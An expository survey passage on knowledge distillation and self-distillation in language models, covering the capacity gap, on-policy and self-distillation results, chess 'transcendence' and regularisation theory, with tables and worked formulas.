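Very small models can struggle with long reasoning. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten students on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. They compared long solutions with short ones from different teachers of similar size, and then a large teacher (72 billion parameters) with a small one (3 billion). These are the average scores on five benchmarks for five of the Qwen2.5 students, in per cent:

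| Student | Long solutions | Short solutions | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Students with up to 3 billion parameters did better with short solutions, while larger ones did better with long solutions. The choice of teacher mattered less for small students, and only the very smallest did clearly better with the small teacher. Some of these differences are probably noise, because each model attempted each problem once and one problem is worth 3.3 points on AIME. A small student with more mathematical knowledge to begin with had less trouble with long solutions, which suggests that missing knowledge is part of the difficulty.

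Researchers call this problem the capacity gap, though Li and colleagues call it the learnability gap. The comparison leaves out how well the students did before distillation. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, repeated the experiments on the Qwen students and added that baseline. In most cases, distillation had made the student worse, so the better of two teachers was only the one that harmed it less. The students were recent chat models that could already reason about mathematics, and Kajitsuka and colleagues suspect that training on the teacher's text overwrote some of that ability.

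They also object that Li and colleagues kept only the problems both teachers had solved. This isolates the effect of how a teacher writes, but it removes a strong teacher's main advantages, which are solving more problems and solving harder ones.

Kajitsuka and colleagues therefore ran a second set of experiments on 15 reasoning tasks where teachers scored over 30 points higher than students on average, and kept every correct solution from each teacher. This time distillation usually helped. With teachers of 14 and 72 billion parameters, it worked consistently on 11 tasks, and on eight of those the smallest students did better with the smaller teacher. But when the teachers differed greatly in accuracy, the stronger one produced students that were as good or better. In a comparison of teachers that wrote short and long solutions, the smallest students did better with the short ones on only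 two of ten tasks.

The capacity gap is therefore real, but it depends on the task, the data and the amount of training. Song and Zheng (2026) note in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that in pretraining too, improving the teacher helps a student of fixed size at first but later hurts it, and that the turning point moves when the student trains for longer.

### Correcting the student's own attempts

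A student trained on a teacher's finished solutions learns to continue from the teacher's work, but in use it has to continue from its own. If it makes a mistake that the teacher never makes, its training contains no examples of how to recover. Lu (2025), in *On-Policy Distillation*, compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions that a beginner gets into.

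Small errors can add up. Suppose a solution takes T steps and the student goes wrong with probability ε at each one. If it never recovers, it loses all the remaining steps, on average about half of them, so the expected loss is roughly εT²/2. With T = 1,000 and ε = 0.0001, that is about 50 steps. If it recovers immediately, the expected loss is εT, or 0.1 steps. Song and Zheng trace the argument to older work on imitation, which found that a learner does better when an expert advises it in the situations it reaches itself.

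On-policy distillation applies this to language models by having the teacher score the student's own attempts. Training minimises

Σₜ [ln s(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) − ln t(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎)]

averaged over attempts y that the student writes, where t is the teacher's probability. This average is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, or reverse KL, from the student's distribution to the teacher's. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the token gets a score of ln(0.05/0.5) = −2.3 and becomes less likely. If the student gave it 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the score is +1.1 and the token becomes more likely. Reinforcement learning, by comparison, usually gives one score to the entire attempt.

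Training on the teacher's text minimises the forward KL, which penalises a student for giving low probability to anything the teacher might write. The reverse KL instead penalises the student for writing things the teacher wouldn't, so a student too small to imitate all of the teacher's approaches can concentrate on one. One weakness of this method is that a low score from the teacher discourages a bad token without showing what should replace it. Song and Zheng also warn that even a good teacher can give misleading scores when it has to continue from the student's mistake.

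On the four competitions, on-policy distillation raised the two small Qwen3 students to 23.1% and 42.6%, compared with 13.5% and 35.1% from training on written solutions. Their teacher scored 59.7%. Results again depend on the teacher, as *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows for one student trained separately with three teachers. Scores are averages over three sets of competition problems, with 256 attempts per problem at a temperature of 0.7:

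| Teacher | Student before | Student after | Teacher's score | Share of the initial gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL | 41.6 | 56.6 | 60.5 | 80% |
| R1-7B | 41.6 | 43.5 | 62.0 | 9% |
| Skywork | 41.6 | 49.4 | 71.1 | 26% |

The teacher with the lowest score produced by far the best student. All three versions of the student scored below their teachers, unlike Zhong and colleagues' student model for household tasks.

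### Going past the teacher on purpose

*Learning beyond Teacher* changes the objective so that an exact copy of the teacher is no longer the best result. It needs a third model, the reference r, which is normally the student before training. The student maximises

λ × E[ln t(y) − ln r(y)] − KL(s ‖ r)

where E is the average over the student's attempts. The first term rewards text that the teacher finds more likely than the reference does. The second holds the student close to the reference. At λ = 1, the terms in r cancel and leave ordinary on-policy distillation. In general, the best possible student satisfies

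ln s(y) = ln t(y) + (λ − 1) [ln t(y) − ln r(y)] + constant

If λ is above 1, the student's target lies beyond the teacher, in the direction from the reference to the teacher. Suppose the next step is a choice between two options, and the reference gives the right one a probability of 0.50 while the teacher gives it 0.80. With λ = 1.25, the target is 0.85. Where the teacher and reference agree, the target is the teacher's probability. Yu and colleagues used the same idea to add the effect of a small model's training to a larger student.

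In the main experiments, the teachers were copies of the student, Qwen3-4B, that reinforcement learning had improved at either mathematics or programming. The direction from reference to teacher was therefore the effect of that training. The method assumes that the training moved the model the right way but not far enough. The researchers measured accuracy at a temperature of 1.0, with 32 attempts at each mathematics problem and four at each programming problem. They also repeated the experiment with teachers that had trained for longer. Averages are in per cent:

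| Model | Mathematics | Programming | Mathematics, longer-trained teacher | Programming, longer-trained teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before | 15.4 | 52.4 | 15.4 | 52.4 |
| Teacher | 46.0 | 61.2 | 51.9 | 63.1 |
| Student, λ = 1 | 46.5 | 60.8 | 51.7 | 62.9 |
| Student, λ = 1.25 | 48.0 | 62.1 | 52.2 | 64.3 |
| Lead over teacher at λ = 1.25 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

The students at λ = 1.25 slightly outperformed their teachers on average. In mathematics, the lead was largest on AIME 2024, at 4.7 points, and was only 0.4 points on the most recent competition. With the longer-trained teacher, the lead nearly disappeared. The researchers chose 1.25 after comparing several values on these same benchmarks, so the results with the shorter-trained teachers may be inflated. At 1.5, the method could become unstable, and accuracy fell.

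To check whether the original mathematics teacher was simply undertrained, the researchers gave it 100 more steps of reinforcement learning. Its score rose from 46.0% to 46.9%, while the student had reached 48.0% after 50 steps of distillation with extrapolation. The longer-trained teacher, with 1,200 steps in all, did better than both, at 51.9%.

The student's mathematics score rose by about 33 points, but ordinary on-policy distillation alone had raised it by 31, so most of the gain came from imitation. The distillation used no correct answers, but the teacher's reinforcement learning did, and comparing the teacher with the reference model passes the effects of that training on to the student.

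The method can also combine specialist models. A single student that learned from both original teachers beat the mathematics teacher by 1.7 points in mathematics and the programming teacher by 0.8 points in programming.

With the 30-billion-parameter teacher, extrapolation improved the two smaller students, but the 1.7B model reached only 25.4% and the 4B model 45.3%, compared with the teacher's 59.7%. When the student and teacher differ in size, the difference between them reflects more than the teacher's extra training. Using the teacher's earlier version as the reference gave better results, but developers often don't have access to it.

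### Help from correct answers and several teachers

Correct answers can also help a student to pass its teacher, as they did for the small student in *Dr. OPD*. In *Distilling Long-CoT Reasoning through Collaborative Step-wise Multi-Teacher Decoding*, Yun, Shin and colleagues (2026) used correct answers to build solutions that no single teacher had written. Three teachers each propose the next step of a solution. A scoring model, which knows the correct answer, computes how likely that answer looks after each proposal:

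score = exp[(1/M) Σₘ ln p(aₘ | the problem, the reasoning so far and a₍<m₎)]

where a₁ to a_M are the tokens of the correct answer. This is the geometric mean of their probabilities, so an answer of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 scores 0.6. The procedure keeps the four best partial solutions, asks the teachers to continue each of them, and repeats until the solutions are complete.

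Students trained on solutions to just 817 problems came close to their three teachers on AIME 2024 and 2025, and the largest student, with 32 billion parameters, outperformed all three. It had much more to learn from than one teacher's output, because the solutions combined steps from models with different strengths and the correct answer guided every step. It also started as an identical copy of one of the teachers, so its lead over that teacher is the amount it improved through training.

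## Language models that teach themselves with extra information

On-policy distillation usually needs a teacher that is better at the task than the student, and for the strongest models no such teacher exists. In early 2026, three papers proposed using the student as its own teacher. One copy of the model sees extra information, such as a worked solution, and teaches a copy that doesn't. *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a critical review from August 2026, describes this as replacing capability with information.

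### How a model marks its own attempt

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, named the method on-policy self-distillation and applied it to mathematics problems with known solutions:

1. The student sees only the problem and writes an attempt.
2. The teacher, a frozen copy of the original model, gets the problem, the reference solution, and then the student's attempt.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities for each next token towards the teacher's, as in ordinary on-policy distillation.

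The teacher writes nothing. For a problem x with solution c and an attempt y of N tokens, the loss is

L = (1/N) Σₙ KL[t(· | x, c, y₍<n₎) ‖ s(· | x, y₍<n₎)]

One of their examples asks for the derivative of 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2. The reference solution finds 6x + 2 and then 14. Suppose the student writes "6x" and gives "+ 2" a probability of 0.70 and "+ 2x" a probability of 0.30 (these numbers are invented). It happens to choose "+ 2x", which is wrong. The teacher has the solution in its prompt and gives the two options 0.98 and 0.02. The loss at this position is

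0.98 ln(0.98/0.70) + 0.02 ln(0.02/0.30) = 0.28

and training makes "+ 2" more likely. Where the two models agree, as they would on "6x", the loss is close to zero.

The solution can also mislead. After its mistake, the student's working leads to 12 + 4 = 16, but the teacher may favour 14 because that is the answer in its prompt. Training then encourages the student to state an answer that its working doesn't support. *Learning from Repaired Reasoning* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness of the method.

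Zhao and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen3 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, another mathematics competition. They compared the method with fine-tuning on the reference solutions and with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that reinforces a model's better attempts at each problem. Scores are average accuracy over 12 attempts per problem, in per cent:

| Model | Before | Fine-tuning on solutions | GRPO, best | Self-distillation, step 100 | Self-distillation, best |
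|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1 | 35.8 | 37.7 | 42.5 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2 | 58.6 | 62.7 | 61.4 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8 | 59.8 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 64.8 |

The "best" columns use the highest score reached on each benchmark during training, which inflates the results for both methods. At step 100, only the smallest model had clearly improved by more than two points. However, self-distillation used much less compute because it made one attempt of about 1,000 tokens per problem, while GRPO made eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens each.

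### Learning from feedback and demonstrations

In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) used feedback on the student's own work as the privileged information, instead of a reference solution. When a program fails, the teacher sees the error message or the failed test, along with a successful attempt if the student has produced one for the same problem. The teacher's weights also change, slowly following the student's.

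On 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench v6, this method raised Qwen3-8B from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. The model trained on the same problems, with half of the test cases visible, so the result measures how well it learned those problems more than how well it would solve new ones. On science questions and tool use, where the test questions were new, the method averaged 70.2% across two models, compared with 66.6% for GRPO, although GRPO did better in biology with both models.

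The feedback also helped with problems the model almost never solved, where reinforcement learning that rewards only success has nothing to learn from until the first success. On problems that the original model had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts, training on the failed attempts found solutions with about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling needed.

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, gave the teacher expert demonstrations. They wanted to teach a model new things without damaging what it could already do. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B learned about natural disasters that happened after its training data ended. These are the percentages of questions it answered with every detail correct:

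| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0 |
| Further pretraining on the articles | 9 |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80 |
| Self-distillation | 89 |
| Original model with the right article in its prompt | 91 |

The student also answered 98% of indirect questions, such as which countries needed aid in 2025, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning. It had clearly learned new facts from the articles.

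In another test, the reasoning model Olmo-3-7B-Think was trained on medical questions whose answers included no reasoning. Fine-tuning on those answers lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%, while self-distillation raised it to 43.7%.

The method depends on the model's ability to use what is in its prompt. On science questions, it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning for a 3-billion-parameter student, but four points better for a 7-billion-parameter student and seven points better for a 14-billion-parameter one. Training took about 2.5 times as much computation as fine-tuning. Students also sometimes began answers with "Based on the text..." when they had no text, a habit they copied from a teacher that had been given one.

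Zhao et al. and Shenfeld et al. both got better results with the forward KL than with the reverse KL of ordinary on-policy distillation. A possible reason is that the reverse KL changes a token's score in proportion to the student's probability for it. Suppose the student gives the right token a probability of 0.001 and one wrong token the rest, while the teacher gives each 0.5. The gradient that raises the right token's score is then 0.499 with the forward KL and only 0.007 with the reverse KL. A student therefore learns faster from the forward KL when it must learn a token to which it gives a very low probability.

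### Two ways to beat the teacher

The teacher and student start as the same model, so "the student beats the teacher" can mean that the student beats the original model either without or with the extra material in its prompt. The student that learned about disasters scored 89 points higher than the original model without the material, but two points lower than the original model with it. On a tool-use task, Shenfeld and colleagues' original model solved 42% of examples alone and 100% with the relevant demonstration, so no student could have beaten it when it had the demonstration.

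Hübotter and colleagues report an exception. In a test of different kinds of feedback, their programming student beat the original model even when that model had the feedback, in per cent:

| In the teacher's prompt | Teacher before training | Student after training |
|---|---|---|
| Program output | 32.5 | 39.9 |
| A successful attempt by the student | 42.4 | 42.6 |
| Both | 42.5 | 48.3 |

Updating the teacher's weights during training explains only part of this. When the weights were frozen at the start, the student still reached 48.8% at its best, compared with 49.3% to 50.6% when they changed slowly. A frozen teacher's prompts still improve during training, because they include the student's latest successful attempts, as determined by the test cases.

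### Evidence that solutions can damage reasoning

A teacher that already knows the answer has little reason to doubt itself. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, measured the effect on a 7-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek-R1. They gave it 100 problems that it could solve only sometimes:

| | Alone | With a full solution |
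|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 30% | 98% |
| Average length in tokens | 13,054 | 1,873 |
| Words such as "wait" and "maybe" per answer | 182.5 | 8.8 |

They then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers it had written without help and, separately, on 800 correct answers it had written with the solution. The first set changed its AIME 2024 score from 54.8% to 51.0%, while the second lowered it to 20.2%. On-policy training with the full solution also lowered the score, by about 40%.

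To test whether losing expressions of uncertainty mattered, the researchers trained the model with GRPO and penalized ten such expressions. Its answers became shorter and its accuracy fell, though less than under self-distillation. Suppressing expressions of doubt therefore probably causes part of the drop in accuracy under self-distillation. The penalty may miss other ways of expressing doubt, and self-distillation may also lower accuracy in other ways.

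Kim, Luo and colleagues think the earlier successes depended on narrow tests. The chemistry questions came from six types of problem, and the programming test reused its training problems. Their own mathematics training data had about 14,000 different problems, and they tested the model on other problems. When they trained on at most 128 problems, self-distillation learned those problems faster than GRPO and with much shorter answers. But the model did worse on new problems than before this training, and the drop was largest with the fewest training problems.

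Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, found losses in all five reasoning models they trained on mathematics solutions, from 0.8 to 6.4 points. One comparison points to the solution as the cause. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with different teachers and measured average accuracy on the same three competitions that Zhao and colleagues used:

| Teacher | Student's score (%) |
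|---|---|
| None (before training) | 37.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, problem only | 39.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, with the solution | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, with the solution | 30.8 |

The larger teacher helped the student when it worked without the solution, but not when it was given the solution. In one attempt that reached the right answer, the student wrote "but" before reconsidering a step. The teacher with the solution gave that word a probability about 300,000 times lower than the student did (a log-ratio of −12.7). A model without the answer may need to reconsider the step to get the problem right. After training, students did at least as well as before when limited to 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, but worse when allowed to reason for longer.

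Zhao and colleagues had raised the same model from 37.1% to 42.5%. Their student used Qwen3's thinking mode in the tests but not during training, and they capped each token's contribution to the loss because stylistic words otherwise dominated it. When Kaur and colleagues turned off thinking during training, Qwen3-4B kept its score (59.1% before, 59.0% after) instead of falling to 53.2%. This prevented the drop but didn't reproduce Zhao and colleagues' gain, so other differences in the training must matter too. Kaur and colleagues also note that later versions of Zhao and colleagues' method exclude words that express deliberation from the feedback.

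### Is it the solution that helps?

Putting a solution in the teacher's prompt tells the teacher the answer, but it also changes how the teacher writes. Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, separated the two by giving the teacher a solution to a different problem. The table shows average accuracy on the three competitions, in per cent:

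| Model | Before | Teacher sees this problem's solution | Teacher sees another problem's solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.9 | 40.5 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking off | 18.7 | 23.1 | 26.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 20.4 | 31.1 | 41.4 |

The unrelated solution worked at least as well on average for every model, so the gain doesn't depend on the teacher having the answer. The two larger models score far higher with thinking on, about 61% in Zhao and colleagues' tests. Much of their gain here may come from the worked example prompting a more careful way of writing that they were already capable of.

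Further tests on the 4-billion-parameter model show that the choice of extra text matters a great deal:

| Added to the teacher's prompt | Average score after training (%) |
|---|---|
| One algebra solution, the same throughout training | 28.5 |
| The same solution with an error in it | 29.6 |
| Solutions to physics problems | 15.9 |
| The right final answer, without working | 15.3 |
| A worked solution to 1 + 1 | 4.3 |
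| Nothing | 0.8 |

A wrong solution to an unrelated problem was far more useful than the right answer to the problem at hand. The last four students all did worse than the untrained model. After training with the 1 + 1 example, answers averaged 19,000 tokens, about three times the length of those after training with the algebra solution. Ichihara and colleagues trained each version only once, so small differences in these tables may be due to chance, but large ones are less likely to be.

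They also found that Zhao and colleagues' gain may have come partly from a difference in thinking mode. In that design, the teacher scores the student's attempts with thinking mode on, while the student writes with it off. For Qwen3-1.7B, this difference alone improved the student, even when the teacher saw no solution.

### Proposed repairs

Several groups have tried to keep the useful part of the teacher's guidance and remove the rest. *Purified OPSD* (2026) adds a teacher that is given the reference solution but not the question. This teacher's preferences show what comes from the solution alone, so the method discounts them in the training target. In the paper's tests, four long-reasoning models trained this way did better than their original versions and than versions trained with standard self-distillation.

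*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) later retested the method. After 100 steps, Qwen3 models scored 0.7 to 1.9 points above their starting scores with purified training, and 1.9 to 3.6 points below them with standard training. So a teacher given the solution can improve a reasoning model, but only slightly.

Another approach is to give the teacher less information. In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced full solutions, which averaged 657 tokens, with hints of 18 to 39 tokens that named a method, described the problem or gave its category. The best hint beat the full solution by 1.4 points for Qwen3-4B and 1.6 for Qwen3-8B, but the full solution was best for Qwen3-1.7B. For the two larger models, the final answer alone did about as well as the full solution. This seems to contradict Ichihara and colleagues, but Tian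 and colleagues also turned thinking mode on for the teacher and off for the student, which may explain some of the gain.

The guidance may also be more useful on failed attempts than on successful ones. In *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026) estimated which change at each token would most improve the student's chance of a right answer, and compared it with the change the teacher would cause. They measured the match by cosine similarity, where 1 means the two changes point the same way and 0 means they are unrelated. For Qwen3-1.7B on yes-or-no reading questions, the average was 0.058 on failed attempts and 0.001 on successful ones, so even on failures most of the guidance had little to do with getting the answer right.

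Two other fixes address this difference. *Learning from Repaired Reasoning* corrects the student's failed attempt and bases the guidance on that correction, so the student can keep the steps it got right. *VISTA* (2026) works on successful attempts, moving the teacher towards the student at selected tokens. Both papers report gains, but neither establishes which parts of a solution a teacher should see.

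### Self-distillation without a solution

A model can improve even with no solution, feedback or stronger teacher. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, had each of six models write one program for each of about 10,000 problems. They removed empty and one-line answers but never checked whether a program worked, and then fine-tuned each model on its own output. These are the percentages of LiveCodeBench v6 problems solved in a single attempt:

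| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.7 | 16.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.0 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 42.4 | 55.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.5 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1 | 68.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.1 | 74.4 |

A model would learn nothing from imitating its own ordinary output, so Zhang, Bai and colleagues changed how the model sampled. They adjusted the temperature and excluded the least likely tokens, which meant the student imitated an altered version of itself.

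Excluding unlikely tokens can reduce the student's mistakes while still letting it try different approaches. Suppose only one token is correct at some point in a program, and the model gives it a probability of 0.90 and spreads the other 0.10 over many wrong tokens. Excluding the wrong tokens raises the correct one's target to 1. At another point, two approaches would both work, with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.40. Their targets become 0.56 and 0.44, so the student can still try either. This fits the rise in Qwen3-30B-Instruct's chance of solving a hard problem at least once in five attempts, from 31.1% to 54.1%.

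Changing the sampling without training was much less effective. The original Qwen3-30B-Instruct never scored above 43.5% at any temperature Zhang, Bai and colleagues tried. They conclude that the models already had abilities that ordinary sampling did not bring out.

The gain may not carry over to other tasks. Kim, Luo and colleagues trained a model on 800 of its own unaided correct answers in mathematics and found no overall gain, though they did not alter the sampling to improve the result. In another coding domain, *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) found a gain from self-distillation when a strict check filtered the programs, but not with a looser check.

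## Mathematical explanations: averaging out errors and regularisation

Suppose a teacher answers yes-or-no questions and gets 20% of them wrong, at random. The questions come in groups of five that share a true answer, and they are so similar that the student has to give one answer to the whole group. The student fits the teacher's labels best by choosing the teacher's more common answer, which is wrong only if the teacher erred at least three times out of five:

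10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058

If a teacher choosing between two labels is wrong on 20% of examples, independently each time, a student that learns the majority label for each group of five examples with the same true label is wrong on 5.8% of groups, although it learned only from the teacher's labels. With groups of 15, the student is wrong on 0.4%. But if the teacher makes the same mistake on every example in 20% of groups, the student is also wrong on 20% of groups.

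The student outperforms the teacher because it can't represent the teacher's individual errors. A student free to answer each question separately could copy all of them, and its error rate would return to 20%.

Neural networks tend to treat similar inputs alike, though they are not forced to. *Who Said What* (2017) describes a test on the MNIST digits in which researchers changed some training labels to a random wrong digit, once, before training began. The network misread 1.01% of test images when trained on correct labels, 2.29% when half the labels were wrong, and 8.23% when 80% were wrong. Even at 80%, the correct digit was the most common label for images of its kind, at 20%, against about 9% for each wrong digit. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) reports that networks also coped with errors that favoured particular wrong digits, as long as the right label stayed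 slightly more likely than any other.

A trained teacher's errors are usually harder to average out than these. Like the student, the teacher treats similar inputs alike, so it tends to misjudge them in the same way. In experiments by Burns and colleagues, student models learned to reproduce errors of this kind.

### A vote among chess players

A model trained on many people's work learns from many teachers, whose mistakes may differ more than a single network's do. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three 50-million-parameter models to predict the next character in written records of chess games from the website Lichess. Each model learned only from players rated up to a limit of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models received neither the board position nor the rules.

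How well the models played depended on the sampling temperature. At 1.0, a model picks each move about as often as the players in its training data did. At 0.001, it nearly always picks the move it assigns the highest probability. At 0.001, the first two models reached ratings of around 1500 against the chess engine Stockfish. That was far above the rating of any player in the first model's training data and about 200 points above the rating limit for the second model's data. The 1500 model did not surpass the players in its training data.

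The low temperature is essential in their theory. If every player is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position, a perfect imitator's move probabilities are the average of the players' probabilities. Its expected result is the average of their results, which can't be better than the best player's. Choosing the most likely move turns the average into a vote. Suppose 40% of players choose the best move in some position, and 10% make each of six different blunders. The imitator plays the best move 40% of the time, and the voter plays it every time. But if 50% of the players make the same blunder, the voter always makes it too.

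In 100 games by the 1000 model, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The estimated chance of winning rose by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but by much more in a few positions. We would expect this pattern if weak players mostly play reasonable moves and lose through occasional blunders that differ from player to player.

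Zhang, Zhu and colleagues think the 1500 model failed because stronger players make more similar moves. They measured how varied the moves were in positions that came up more than 100 times, and found that variety fell as the rating limit rose. This trend rests on only three datasets and excludes most middlegame positions, because nearly all of them are unique. Since two models with different data both stopped near 1500, there may also be a limit to how well a model of this size can play without seeing the board. The researchers describe the effect as "just denoising of errors" and say it is no evidence of new abstract reasoning.

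*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025) tested the vote more directly, using invented facts that no model could have learned in pretraining. It simulated experts who each knew a random 20% of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest. A GPT-2 model trained on text from 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. At a temperature of 1.0, it scored close to the experts' 20%.

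Real people often share misconceptions, which would defeat the vote. Abreu and colleagues show that a model can still beat every expert if people write more about what they know. For two experts a and b, the condition is that

E[(rₐ − r_b)(gₐ − g_b)] > 0

where r is how well an expert does on a question and g is the probability that a text on that question comes from that expert. A lawyer and a cryptographer who mostly keep to their own subjects satisfy it. The model then has correct answers to copy on both subjects, so it outperforms each expert without correcting a single mistake. Abreu and colleagues also describe a third route, in which a model combines one expert's fact with another's to answer a question that neither could. Averaging has no part in that.

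### Why a few rounds help and many hurt

In self-distillation there is only one teacher, trained on the same examples as the student, but averaging can still take place across similar examples. *Understanding Self-Distillation and Partial Label Learning in Multi-Class Classification with Label Noise* (Jeong and Chung, 2024) derives the student's outputs exactly in a simplified setting and shows that each round of distillation averages labels among examples with similar features. This helps at first, especially when some labels are wrong, but performance declines with more rounds.

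Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, had earlier found the same rise and fall when fitting a curve to numerical labels. Training selects the function with the smallest penalty (for sharp bends, for example) among those whose mean squared error on the labels is at most ε. The next round replaces the labels with that function's predictions and keeps the same ε and penalty.

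The labels can be split into patterns, much as a sound can be split into tones. Each pattern k has a positive number dₖ, which is large if the penalty tolerates the pattern and small if it punishes it. With a penalty on bends, smooth patterns have large values and jagged ones small values. After t rounds of self-distillation, the share of pattern k that remains is

[dₖ / (dₖ + c₀)] × [dₖ / (dₖ + c₁)] × … × [dₖ / (dₖ + c_t)]

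where the first factor comes from the teacher's training and each later factor from one round. The number cᵢ is the strength of the regularisation in round i, and it takes whatever value uses up the allowed error. Every factor is below 1, and the factors for jagged patterns are the smallest. The student can therefore use fewer and fewer patterns as the rounds go on.

As an invented example, suppose the truth is a smooth pattern of size 1 with d = 1, and the labels also contain a jagged pattern of noise of size 0.5 with d = 0.1. To keep it simple, let c be 0.1 in every round:

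| Model | Smooth pattern (truth: 1) | Jagged pattern (truth: 0) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.071 |
| First student | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.046 |
| Second student | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.066 |
| Third student | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.101 |

The first student improves because removing noise helps more than shrinking the signal hurts. By the second round most of the noise has gone, and further shrinking mainly removes signal. In the full theory c also grows from round to round, so the decline speeds up until the function collapses to zero everywhere. Mobahi and colleagues prove that this takes more than (s/√ε − 1)/κ rounds, where s is the typical size of the labels and κ is the largest d divided by the smallest. With s = 1, ε = 0.0001 and κ = 10, the function cannot collapse in the first nine rounds, though it may get worse. If ε is zero, every student reproduces its teacher.

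The theory covers squared error and an explicit penalty, and it describes neural networks only approximately, when they are very wide. Its main prediction still held when Mobahi and colleagues ran long chains of self-distillation on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Accuracy on the original training labels fell from round to round, while test accuracy rose and then fell. The second-round decline that Pham and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 is also consistent with the theory.

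Under this theory, even the first student may not improve on its teacher. If the true function is jagged, or the teacher is already too smooth, a single round can make the fit worse. Mobahi and colleagues also prove that, in this setting, one ordinary fit with a suitably changed penalty gives exactly the same function as t rounds of self-distillation, so self-distillation does nothing here that ordinary fitting can't.

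Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression*, worked out exactly when one round helps in ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty λ on large coefficients. Their student trains on the usual mixture of true labels and teacher's predictions, with weight ξ on the predictions. Its predictions are then

(1 − ξ) × teacher + ξ × pure imitator

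where the pure imitator is a student trained on the teacher's predictions alone. The best ξ is positive if a larger λ would have improved the teacher, and negative if a smaller λ would have. A student should therefore imitate a teacher that was regularised too weakly and move away from one that was regularised too strongly. A pure imitator of the second kind of teacher can do worse than the teacher.

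With the best ξ, the student beats the teacher at every λ except where a small change in λ would not affect the teacher's error, such as at the teacher's own best setting. So in this model, many of the student's wins are only evidence that the teacher's λ was poorly chosen. However, Dang and colleagues give a condition under which the best student also beats the best-tuned teacher.

### How much repeated rounds can gain

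Mobahi and colleagues studied pure imitation, where later rounds eventually make the student worse. Pareek, Du and Oh (2024), in *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation*, let the student use the true labels in every round, and tuned ξ, the weight on the teacher's predictions, separately each time. Extra rounds then can't worsen the best achievable result, because setting ξ to zero recovers a model trained on labels alone. Each round also adds an adjustable number that helps control how much each direction in the data shrinks.

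They measure excess risk, the part of the squared error that remains after subtracting unavoidable noise. Write n for the number of examples, γ² for the variance of the noise in the labels and r for the number of independent directions in the inputs. For a certain family of problems they prove that

- r rounds of self-distillation can reach an excess risk of at most γ²/n
- ordinary ridge regression has at least 0.98 rγ²/n, however well its penalty is tuned
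- a single round has at least about 0.0019 rγ²/n.

With 100 directions, repeated self-distillation therefore has about a hundredth of the excess risk of ordinary training. The bound for a single round is much weaker and establishes an advantage for repeating only when r is above about 517, though repeating may also help at smaller values.

These problems are favourable because the inputs vary by a different amount in every direction and the true relationship lies along just one of them. The best treatment is to keep that direction and shrink all the others, which ridge regression can't do with one penalty. Pareek and colleagues prove that no number of rounds beats well-tuned ridge regression if the inputs vary equally in all directions or the true relationship is spread evenly over them.

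The experiments on real data were similarly mixed. On air-quality data, the test error was 2.01 for ridge regression, 1.99 after one round of self-distillation and 1.06 after two, a reduction of 47%. On household energy-use data, self-distillation gave no improvement.

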